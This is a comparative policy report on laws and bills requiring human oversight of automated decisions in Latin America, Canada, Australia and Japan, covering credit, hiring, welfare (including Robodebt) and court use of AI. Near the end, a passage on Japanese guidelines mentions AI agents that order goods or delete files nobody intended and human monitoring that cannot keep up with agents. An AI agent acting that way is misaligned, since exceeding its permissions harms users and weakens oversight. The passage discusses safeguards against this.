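| What supervisors must be able to do | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system (Article 20) | Understand, interpret, decide and intervene (Article 8) |

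The most serious loss is the draft's Article 11, which reserved certain decisions for humans. Under the Senate's text, a person may be able to challenge an irreversible decision but has no guarantee that a human made it. The Senate's text also omits the draft's reference to automation bias, which South Korea's guideline doesn't mention either. Regulators could restore the reference when they explain what "understand" and "interpret" mean.

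Businesses had opposed much of the bill's structure from the start. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, write that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles, without heavier duties for riskier systems. In 2024 a Senate committee tried and failed to vote on the text. Brasil de Fato attributed the failure to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and to resistance on the right.

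The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a softer version of the bill on November 28, 2024, and defended it as a balance between fundamental rights and technological development. At the CNI's request, he had removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and provisions that let workers help prepare impact assessments. Helping to prepare them would have given employees a say before their employer started using a system, and a right to review afterward cannot replace that. Gomes rejected another senator's amendments to delete the remaining provisions on work, and the chapter on rights did not change in this last stage.

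The final text had support from both sides, including the banking federation Febraban and the Coalition for Digital Rights. Febraban's support is surprising because the government had vetoed human review five years earlier, partly to protect lending. Febraban may have backed the Senate's text because it does not list credit scoring as high-risk, as the 2023 draft did. Regulators could still add credit scoring to the list, or treat a loan as an essential service.

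### The delay in the Chamber

In May 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee on the bill, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*. The committee ended the year without a vote, although Ribeiro had said there would be one, Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported. That December the government sent Congress a second bill, which would have the ANPD coordinate AI regulation.

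Motta and Ribeiro then agreed that Ribeiro would present the final report on May 19, 2026, and that the full Chamber would vote on May 27. That plan failed, which TozziniFreire attributes to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. Motta next aimed for a committee vote by June 9, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026), but the report was still unfinished on that date. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) says Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes the deputies made. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections.

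No new date seems to have been set since the elections. On October 1 the bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On December 2 Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on December 23, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities, as Grandi (2026) reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. The deputies passed a bill on competition in digital markets that week, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

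If the Chamber does not vote on the AI bill before the recess, the bill goes to the deputies who take office on February 1, 2027. It should remain active, because under its rules the Chamber does not shelve bills from the Senate when a new term begins.

Sectoral regulators have filled only part of the gap. The medical council's resolution, which took effect in August 2026, also prohibits AI from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The telecommunications regulator has made eight AI principles binding on operators, but human oversight is not among them.

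### A separate bill for consumers

On June 23, 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a consumer bill that would restore human review more directly. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), Deputy David Soares merged three earlier bills into the text. Consumers could ask what criteria led to an automated decision, such as a refusal of credit, then appeal it and request human review. Companies could still withhold trade secrets.

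This would help the woman with no Brazilian credit history without requiring anyone to decide whether her bank's software was high-risk. It would probably not help a job applicant, who is not the employer's customer. Neither this bill nor another proposal, Bill 762/2026, is law. According to Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), Bill 762/2026 would require human review of potentially harmful automated decisions by high-impact systems and make providers strictly liable for damage from system failures in consumer cases.

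### What a human reviewer would cost

The industry argument of 2019 depends on how many people would ask for a review and how long each review would take. Suppose a lender's software refuses 300,000 applications a month. If 1% of applicants object and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, the lender needs 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time employees. If 10% object and each case takes half an hour, it needs 15,000 hours, or more than 90 employees. The smaller workload would hardly threaten a lender of that size, but the larger one might.

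The government's fear that the supply of credit would shrink is harder to justify. A right to review does not oblige the bank to approve the loan, and the reviewer can apply the same lending policy as the software. Bad loans would increase only if reviewers overruled the software and were usually wrong when they did.

Critics in business also complain of uncertainty. A May article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that a bill meant to make the law predictable could make it less predictable if deputies left it unchanged. The human review provisions support that complaint, because a company cannot tell how many reviewers to hire until regulators explain how context, risk and the "state of the art" limit the right to human review.

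Zanatta and Rielli, who work for the rights group Data Privacy Brasil, wanted the Chamber to pass the Senate's text without weakening it. They argue that a federal law without specific rules for high-risk systems would be ineffective, and the history of Article 20 supports them. It has given Brazilians a general right to review for years, but a company can still satisfy the article's wording by running the same software again.

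## Oversight in the laws and bills of Chile, Peru and Colombia

Peru has binding rules on human oversight of AI. Chile has a bill in its Senate, and its Congress recently postponed a data protection law. Colombia's bills have repeatedly lapsed before passing, but its Constitutional Court has limited how judges may use AI.

### Peru's high-risk uses

Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 mainly promotes AI and contains little detail. Most of the duties are in a regulation from the prime minister's office, the *Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). The regulation took effect on January 22, 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) by the law firm Osterling.

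The regulation prohibits some uses outright, such as predicting from someone's profile that they will commit a crime. The high-risk uses include:

- running critical infrastructure;
- assessing schoolchildren, unless the software only supplements a teacher's assessment;
- hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers;
- deciding who gets a social program, in what order, and when it ends;
- credit scoring, except to detect fraud;
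- deciding who gets health care, and guiding diagnosis.

A catch-all category also covers any use that endangers life or basic rights and is very hard for people to supervise. A company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by pointing to its model's complexity. Brazil's bill is more lenient because it makes an exception for disproportionate effort.

### What Peru's supervisors must be able to do

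Article 7 of the regulation requires human oversight of all AI systems, and people must intervene where necessary to correct, modify or stop them. For high-risk systems, Articles 28 and 31 also require, at a minimum, that the staff involved be trained so that the system's results do not bias them, and that they be able to stop, correct or invalidate its decisions.

The first condition addresses automation bias, but training may not help much if an official has to check 300 cases in a day, and the regulation sets no limit on workload. The regulation also doesn't require a person to make or look at each decision. A ministry could let software refuse applications by itself as long as a trained official supervised it and had the power to reverse the refusals.

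Job applicants in Peru may have less protection than the list of high-risk uses suggests. The two staff conditions apply to decisions that could have a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance, or access to programs and basic services, but not employment. If Derek Mobley had applied for jobs in Peru, an employer could have accepted that its screening software was high-risk but argued that it needed no trained supervisor. Mobley could have cited the general principle in Article 7, but it is much vaguer than the staff conditions.

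The regulation identifies more clearly who has duties. An "implementer" is anyone who integrates or deploys AI in a production or operating process, so the term clearly covers a bank that builds a model for its own lending, unlike in South Korea. But the duty to supervise falls on the "developer or implementer", and the regulation doesn't specify which must provide the supervisor when they are different companies. As in South Korea, the only supervisor might then be a vendor's employee who cannot overturn a client's decision.

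Public bodies must also assess the impact of a high-risk system before they develop or introduce it. Companies can choose whether to do the assessment, and the government promises to promote some form of recognition for those that do.

### Deadlines and enforcement in Peru

The regulation phases in the oversight duties, along with those on transparency and impact assessment.

| Deadline | Public bodies | Companies |
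| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 | National executive, Congress, courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, social health insurance, state companies | Transport, commerce and work; small companies |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
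| September 2029 | None | All other uses |

Municipalities of types D to G can choose whether to apply these duties, depending on their resources. This is realistic, but a resident's protection can then depend on which municipality runs the software.

Peru's Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, supervises compliance. It can demand information, send recommendations and technical alerts, and give binding opinions on what the rules mean. It cannot fine anyone under the regulation. It reports officials who fail to comply to the comptroller general, and refers possible violations of rights to the competent authority, such as the data protection or consumer agency. A company that appointed no supervisor but had broken no other law might therefore face no penalty.

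A bill in Peru's Congress would make breaches of the AI law and its regulation punishable under the rules for each sector. Banks and hospitals already have regulators that could enforce this. The bill would help less in sectors where no regulator has much experience checking software.

### Chile's AI bill

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced Chile's AI bill, Boletín 16.821-19, on May 7, 2024 (Poder Judicial de Chile, *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, 2024). The bill's first principle was human intervention and oversight, which meant that AI should be a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under their control.

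Article 8 of the bill set out duties for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human supervision, accuracy and security. Developers would have to design these systems so that people could supervise them effectively, as under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. This would make supervision possible, but the bank or ministry using the system would still need someone to carry it out.

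Chile's Congress merged the bill with an earlier one from 2023 and kept human oversight in Article 8. The Chamber of Deputies then sent the merged text to the Senate. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) criticises tensions and limitations in the bill's design.

President José Antonio Kast's current government wants to replace the whole text. In August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's version incongruous and too focused on European-style prevention and prohibitions. She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which aims to attract investment and innovation. According to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026), experts warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

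Lincolao's draft also met resistance inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on November 4 that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections. One objection was to the cost of a tax break that would let technology companies write off their investments immediately. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the bill moved forward in the Senate at about the same time, with the stated aim of a law proportionate to each technology's context and actual impact. Such a law could keep strong oversight for benefits and loans and drop it for trivial uses, but it could also let companies decide for themselves how much supervision is proportionate.

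### Chile's right to object to automated decisions

Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, was published in December 2024 (Diario Oficial, 2024) and does not depend on the AI bill. Article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not to be subject to, automated decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that another law authorises with safeguards.

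Even where an exception applies, the organisation must explain the decision, provide human intervention, and let the person give their view and ask for a review. Article 8 bis closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not limit the right to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer would have more trouble avoiding it by having a recruiter click "reject". It also expressly states the right to an explanation. *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making* (2026) describes the express right as a deliberate departure by Chile's legislators, but technically hard to apply to AI. The new data protection agency would have to work out what an adequate explanation contains.

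Chileans are still waiting for these rights mainly because that agency was not set up on time. It should have been operating by June 1, 2026, six months before the law was due to take effect. In August it still did not exist, and associations of large companies were asking for a delay because of the legal uncertainty (Marusic, 2026, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*). In mid-November Congress passed a bill moving the law's start from December 1, 2026 to October 15, 2027 (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*).

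The delay was not meant to weaken the duties, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The bill also enlarges the agency's council from three members to five and lets the government appoint the members early. The government hopes the members will settle how to apply the law before October 2027, El Mostrador reported in *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Companies would then know what counts as human intervention before they had to provide it, whereas British companies still do not know what counts.

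### Colombia's unfinished bills

Under Colombia's Constitution, a bill lapses at the end of the legislative year, on June 20, unless at least one house has given it a first debate, and Congress cannot consider any bill for more than two legislative years. Bills on fundamental rights can require a special type of statute, which Congress must pass within one year. An AI bill can therefore fail because committees were too busy to debate it in time, even if no one voted against it.

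Colombia's Bill 442 of 2025 got as far as a committee report recommending what to do with it, the Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442*. The next leading bill, number 043 in the Senate and 324 in the House, had almost the same title. According to El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas*, the science ministry filed this bill, which drew on the EU's risk categories and proposed a national supervisory authority and a plan to help workers adapt. The bill also called for effective human supervision of sensitive decisions. The Colombian proposals are weaker on what would make supervision meaningful and on how someone could contest an automated decision.

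The Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025) supported the new bill on December 4, 2025. The bill was apparently still in committee on March 26, 2026, because the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a working group on AI regulation, sent comments to the committee leaders that day. The committees then had about twelve weeks to hold the first debate, or supporters would have had to start again in the new Congress that met in July. By August the Centro Democrático party had drafted a narrower bill on AI in the workplace, the *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). None of these bills seems to have become law.

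### What Colombian judges and companies must already do

Ruling T-323 of 2024 by Colombia's Constitutional Court concerned a judge who had asked ChatGPT questions while deciding whether a health insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had not let the chatbot replace judicial reasoning. But it held that judges who use AI must disclose it, check the output and protect personal data. They may not leave it to AI to interpret the law, weigh the evidence or decide the case.

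This makes judgments a reserved decision in Colombia. The Court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council adopted in December 2024. The ruling does not cover officials who decide on benefits, although a lawyer could argue by analogy that they should also give their own reasons.

Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, issued instructions on AI in August 2024. Organisations must consider whether using personal data in an AI system is necessary and proportionate. They must also keep the data accurate and assess the effects on privacy before starting a high-risk project. These instructions could prevent some wrong decisions, but they do not give people a right to human review of a decision.

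### A refused benefit in three countries

Suppose a government agency's software refuses an older woman a cash benefit because a database wrongly lists her as owning a second home.

| | Peru | Chile | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be watching | Trained staff who can stop, correct or invalidate the decision; optional in some municipalities | Nobody under an AI law; the AI bill may require it | Nobody under an AI law |
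| What she can do | Ask for an explanation, report the agency, or use the ordinary appeal | From October 2027, object and get an explanation, human intervention and a review | Have her data corrected, appeal, or ask a judge to protect her basic rights |
| Who can order a correction | The agency on appeal, a court, or the data protection authority for the data | From October 2027, the data protection agency; also the courts | The agency on appeal, or a judge |

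Peru has required national agencies to have a supervisor since September 2026. The supervisor would probably miss the mistake, because a refusal based on a second home looks normal. An explanation would help the woman more, because she knows she owns only one home. The regulation requires an explanation when a system's decision affects human rights, as refusing a benefit arguably does.

Chile's Article 8 bis fits the case best, once it applies. If a statute lets the agency decide by software, the woman may lose the right to refuse an automated decision, but she keeps the rights to an explanation, human intervention and review. Whether such a statute exists is a question of administrative law. *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, begins with the legal basis for using AI in administrative decisions in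 Chile, and its limits.

In Colombia, the woman would mostly use remedies that were not created for AI. The fastest is probably the *tutela*, in which a judge has ten days to decide whether someone has violated a person's fundamental rights. The judge can order the agency to reconsider her case but, under T-323, must not leave the ruling to a chatbot. The data protection authority is less useful because it cannot fine public bodies and has to refer them to the inspector general.

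### The European model without European enforcement

The free-expression research centre CELE finds that Peru's regulation broadly follows the EU AI Act's risk-based approach. Their high-risk lists share much of the same content, and both provide for the power to stop or override a system. The main differences are that Peru's regulation does not require companies to assess a system's impact beforehand and contains no fines. Chile's data protection law is at least as strong on paper as the European one. Its AI bill was initially close to the EU AI Act but is moving away from it.

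Local critics doubt that Peru's institutions are ready. The digital rights group Hiperderecho's *IA en el Perú* (2025), whose subtitle translates as "regulation ready, data pending", counts human supervision among the regulation's key measures but finds a blind spot common to most of its duties. Poor data weakens oversight because a supervisor who has only the same faulty records as the software has little chance of correcting it.

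Peru's requirements may also be hard to fund, because the decree makes public bodies pay for them from their existing budgets. A ministry that introduced software because it had too few staff would have to train some of those same staff to supervise it. This makes Chile's decision to wait for its agency look better, although the delay leaves people without the new rights for another ten months.

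## Proposed duties that were dropped: Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both proposed requiring companies to keep high-risk AI under human supervision, but neither country still has a general AI law in progress. Canada's bill lapsed when a session of Parliament ended in January 2025, and the next government chose not to revive it. Australia's proposal never became a bill.

### Canada's first text

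The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was one of three acts in Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022. It covered private companies, since federal departments already had their own directive. According to the Library of Parliament, a company would have had to assess whether its system was "high-impact", take measures against harm and biased output, and check that those measures worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a description of the system, and tell the minister about actual or likely material harm.

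None of these duties would have required a person to supervise the system. A company could have used software to track error rates and counted that as monitoring. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but the company would not have needed its own staff to watch for that risk. The bill also left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

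In 2023, the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* promised more. Developers would have to design high-impact systems so that the people running them could exercise "meaningful oversight", which included being able to interpret the output. Operators might have to log the output and intervene when needed. But these were examples of what the regulations could require, and the government expected that writing the regulations and bringing them into force would take two years after the bill passed.

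### The minister's amendments

In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would put human oversight duties in the statute itself. A developer would have to build in features "that permit human oversight" before releasing a high-impact system, and whoever managed the system's operations would have to ensure that people were overseeing it (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets the old and new wording side by side, which shows how much of the bill Champagne wanted to replace.

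| Matter | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Amendments, November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact systems | Left to regulations | Seven classes of use, which regulations could change |
| Human oversight | Not mentioned in the duties | Developers build in the features; operators provide the people |
| Danger during use | Notify the minister of material harm | Stop the system if it causes serious harm or the safeguards against such harm fail |
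| Audits | Minister orders the company to arrange one | A commissioner within the ministry can also conduct one |

The seven classes were employment, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. The employment class named recruitment and referral as well as hiring, so it would have covered the kind of software that Derek Mobley says rejected him. An employer that bought such software would probably have counted as managing its operations and needed its own supervisor. South Korea's law leaves unclear whether such an employer needs one. A bank using a lending model it had built itself would also have been an operator. The main gap was that the act would have covered only interprovincial and international trade, so a local business might have escaped it.

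Canada's proposed duty to stop a system was stricter than South Korea's guideline, which presents emergency stops as something to consider. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, or a failure of the safeguards against it, would have had to investigate. If the suspicion was correct, the operator would have had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards, and report to the commissioner. The ministry meant this to include near misses. For example, if triage software ranked a heart attack as non-urgent and a nurse happened to notice in time to prevent harm, the operator would still have had to stop the software if its own safeguards could not have prevented the harm. The duty would rarely have helped job applicants, because the ministry's examples of serious harm were death and bodily injury.

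Champagne also proposed human oversight for general-purpose systems. The ministry reasoned that people would use them in unexpected ways, so testing before release could not identify every risk.

Even after the amendments, the bill did not specify what an overseer had to be able to do. Companies would have had to describe their staff's training, but the bill left it to regulations to settle whether the overseer needed authority to overrule the software. The AI part also gave a rejected applicant no right to a review. The privacy part offered people an explanation of an automated decision but, unlike Quebec's law, no way to have the decision reviewed, as a member of Parliament pointed out in a hearing (openparliament.ca).

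### Why the Canadian bill failed

Champagne told the committee that the most consistent feedback on the bill since 2022 had been a request for more clarity. The original bill left details to regulations, which a government can update as technology changes, but members of Parliament would have had to approve duties without knowing which companies they would apply to.

The timing of consultation made this worse. The government planned to consult widely on which systems should count as high-impact only after the bill had passed. Companies and advocacy groups therefore had to press for basic changes while the bill was before Parliament, and the full amendments came 17 months after it was introduced. According to a commentary in Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, the amendments were welcome but had done little for the bill's chances of passing.

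Most of the delay in committee was over other issues. In June 2023 the Conservatives moved to split the bill into three parts, to be studied and voted on separately, and the Liberals called this a delaying tactic, according to openparliament.ca. The committee later reached an impasse over a new privacy tribunal. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party doubted there was still time for the AI part to pass both houses. Opposition members and the government blamed each other for the delay. In November 2024 the committee extended its pause until at least February 2025, with a long list of amendments still to consider, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*.

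The bill then died on January 6, 2025, when prorogation ended the session of Parliament (Gowling WLG, 2025). I doubt this was the decisive cause, because the bill was already running out of time before the next election and a new government can always reintroduce a lapsed bill. Canada's government later reintroduced much of the privacy part but left out the AI act.

### Canada's present policy

Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech in the job, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, 2025). He told The Logic (2025) that the government would not bring back the old act in full but might revive parts of it.

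Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 contains no plans for AI-specific regulation, according to the law professor Geist (2026) in *AI for All, Details to Follow*. It relies on privacy and online safety laws and voluntary certification. Geist thinks dropping an EU-style act is justifiable because few countries have adopted that model and the EU has struggled to implement it. But he argues that privacy and online safety laws do not address all the risks, such as those from automated hiring decisions.

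Bill C-36, the privacy bill that Solomon introduced on June 15, 2026, would let people respond to such decisions. It applies when software makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. According to Gowling WLG, the person could ask for an explanation and make written representations to a human employee "able to review the decision", though that employee would not necessarily have to review it. Because the bill covers recommendations, a company could not avoid it by having an employee approve the software's score. The bill may also exclude most job applicants, because it could keep a limit in Canada's current federal privacy law, which covers applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines.

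C-36 was still at first reading in August, according to the Parliament of Canada (2026). Geist estimates that its rules would not operate until about 2030, partly because a new regulator has to be set up first, as reported in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

### Australia's fifth guardrail

Australia's industry department published its proposals paper in September 2024. It contained ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI:

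1. Set up and publish an accountability process.
2. Manage risks.
3. Protect systems and govern their data.
4. Test systems and monitor them in use.
5. Enable human control or intervention, to achieve meaningful human oversight.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI or its decisions.
7. Let affected people challenge its use or results.
8. Share information along the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
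10. Undergo assessments of compliance.

Under the fifth guardrail, people would have had to be able to understand a high-risk system, oversee its operation and intervene where necessary. This duty would have applied across the supply chain and throughout the system's life, so a developer could not have left oversight to its customers. The guardrail called for "control or intervention", so an employer, for example, could have had a recruiter decide every application, or let software reject people while someone monitored it and could step in. The seventh guardrail would have helped an applicant whom the monitor missed. Canada's proposed AI act had no equivalent to the seventh guardrail.

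The department did not settle how to make the guardrails binding. It offered three options: changing existing laws one area at a time, passing a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or passing a single AI act.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, released the same day, had nearly the same ten guardrails, except that the last one asked companies to engage with the people their systems affect instead of undergoing an assessment. It was meant to help companies prepare for the mandatory rules. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, condensed the standard into six practices, one of which is to maintain human control. The National AI Plan set the mandatory scheme aside in December 2025, so maintaining human control remained voluntary.

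The Australian government dropped the guardrails mainly because the country already had laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. Existing regulators could enforce these laws and identify any gaps. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete. The government also wanted to attract investment. It funded an AI Safety Institute to study risks and advise regulators.

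Critics answer that existing laws leave gaps and that voluntary guidance mainly influences companies that are already careful. Ed Husic, the minister who published the proposals, argued for a single AI act after he left the cabinet in 2025. I think the critics are right about human oversight. A rejected job applicant who proves discrimination can win compensation, but discrimination law does not require the employer to have anyone monitor the software.

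### Robodebt

Australians who want binding rules often cite Robodebt, a federal scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data generally showed earnings over a longer period, often a full year. The software spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income for each fortnight in which she had correctly reported none, and calculate that she owed money.

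Officials had previously used a mismatch in the data as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work. Recipients were asked to explain the difference, sometimes years later, and the scheme used the average if they did not provide other evidence. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

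The Royal Commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its July 2023 report. The commission found that the responsible department had received legal advice in 2014 that the averaging plan did not fit the law, but that ministers approved the scheme without being properly told it needed new legislation. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems.

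Robodebt is a strong argument for binding rules, since internal warnings did not stop it, but a weaker one for the fifth guardrail in particular. The software was not advanced AI, and it calculated what its designers intended, so a supervisor looking for malfunctions might have found none. Officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove them, but the department kept using averaging for other people. An outside body with power to audit the method would probably have helped more than another official with power to stop the system.

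### What Australian agencies must disclose

The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the recommended framework in November 2024, but no general law had resulted by the end of 2025.

A narrower duty takes effect on December 10, 2026, under amendments to Australia's Privacy Act. Federal agencies and the businesses the Act covers, generally those with turnover above A$3 million, must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved.

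The duty also covers software that only contributes to a decision, so an employer is not exempt just because a recruiter approves the software's result. But it does not require anyone to notify the rejected applicant, explain the result or review it. Someone in Mobley's position could learn from a privacy policy that an employer screens applicants with software, but not what the software did with their own application. Someone who received a Robodebt notice could have learned that the agency automated its debt decisions, but not necessarily that it averaged incomes.

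### Delay in Parliament and a change of policy

Canada and Australia each made human oversight part of a much larger scheme. Canada postponed the details of its duties, and Australia postponed the choice of what kind of law to pass. By the time each scheme was abandoned, a different minister was in charge and the government was more concerned about discouraging investment. Because the oversight duty was dropped with the rest of the scheme, neither government had to show that human supervision was useless or too expensive.

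The Canadian proposal got much further than Australia's. Parliament spent years on the bill before a dispute over privacy enforcement used up the time. The Conservatives had suggested a separate bill for the AI rules, which would at least have let members vote on those rules themselves. Australia's government never introduced a bill, so it faced no such procedural obstacle, and its decision was more clearly a policy choice.

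The replacements for the dropped duties also differ. If Bill C-36 passes, Canadians will be able to raise objections with a person, though perhaps not until 2030. Australians will get the new disclosures from December 10, 2026, but will need to use another law to object.

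## Human oversight as guidance without penalties: Japan and India

Australia turned to voluntary guidance after dropping its mandatory guardrails, while Japan and India chose guidance from the start. Both governments advise companies to keep people in control of AI, but neither can fine a company just for ignoring that advice.

### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI promotion law took full effect on September 1, 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the law has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 really concerns companies. Article 7 asks companies to try to become more efficient by using AI and obliges them to cooperate with government policy. It does not require anyone to supervise an AI system, so an employer could let software reject job applicants without human review and not break this law.

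Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. It adopted the first in December 2025. Article 16 lets it study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved.

Most of the practical detail is in the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), issued by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The guidelines predate the law and were first published in April 2024. They are addressed to developers, providers (who build AI into a service) and business users (who use it in their own work). An employer that buys screening software is clearly a business user under the guidelines, but its position under South Korea's Act is uncertain.

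### Advice for developers, providers and users

Some of the advice applies to all three. Companies should make sure people can control the AI, with regular monitoring where necessary, depending on how serious and likely the harm is. To avoid unfair results, they should also "consider implementing timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". A company that considered this and decided against it could argue it had followed the advice.

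The ministries are firmer about automation bias. They call measures against it essential and suggest training staff to understand the AI's limits and having anyone who approves its judgment first work out their own reasons for doing so. The second measure is demanding, since it takes longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly took to sign a denial.

Developers get the most technical advice, in the Japanese-language appendix, 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026). They can design a system to fall back on fixed rules or a person's final decision when something goes wrong, and they should plan in advance how to respond to harm, for example by restoring an earlier version, disconnecting the system or shutting it down. The appendix also lists situations that call for human judgment:

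- statistical predictions are too uncertain;
- the decision seriously affects someone, who will need a convincing reason for it;
- the training data contains social prejudice that could lead to discrimination.

Software that predicts which job applicants will perform well could easily meet all three conditions. However, the employer decides whether anyone reads the applications, so the developer can make human judgment possible but cannot ensure it.

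Providers should regularly check for bias in the system's inputs, outputs and reasons, and ask the developer to reassess the model if necessary. They should also check whether the service arbitrarily narrows its users' decisions. For example, a recruiter who sees only the ten highest-scoring applicants has little chance to consider anyone the software ranked lower.

The advice for business users comes closest to Derek Mobley's situation. A company that uses AI output to help evaluate someone should tell that person, have a human make a reasonable judgment that allows for automation bias, and explain the result if asked. It should also set up a help desk where appropriate. Colorado will require similar steps from January 2027, but the Japanese guidelines give applicants no right to demand them.

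The appendix describes a hiring example in which a corporate group trains software on past application forms and hiring results to give its recruiters reference information. Elsewhere it warns against using AI's judgment unchanged in recruitment, and against recruiters making the final decision without checking the software because they trust it too much.

### Agents that act faster than people can watch

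The previous edition, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), already contained the advice on controllability, human judgment and automation bias. The 2026 edition adds material on AI agents and on "physical AI", such as warehouse robots, which by definition acts without human intervention. A person overseeing such a robot therefore has to set its limits and stop it when necessary, rather than approve each movement.

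An agent might order goods or delete files when nobody meant it to. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries' response is to build in human judgment and give an agent only the permissions it needs. One example in the appendix is an airline's agent that suggests a destination, finds seats and completes the booking. Its designers could let it search freely but require the traveller's approval before it paid. The guidelines do not specify which steps need approval. Jeong Jun-hwa wants companies in South Korea to settle that question in advance.

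A footnote in the appendix acknowledges that human monitoring alone may well fail to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems as agents become more autonomous, and suggests studying ways for AI systems to monitor one another. This could work better than a person watching thousands of messages a second, but someone would still have to decide what the monitoring system should stop and check that it does.

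### Pressure without fines

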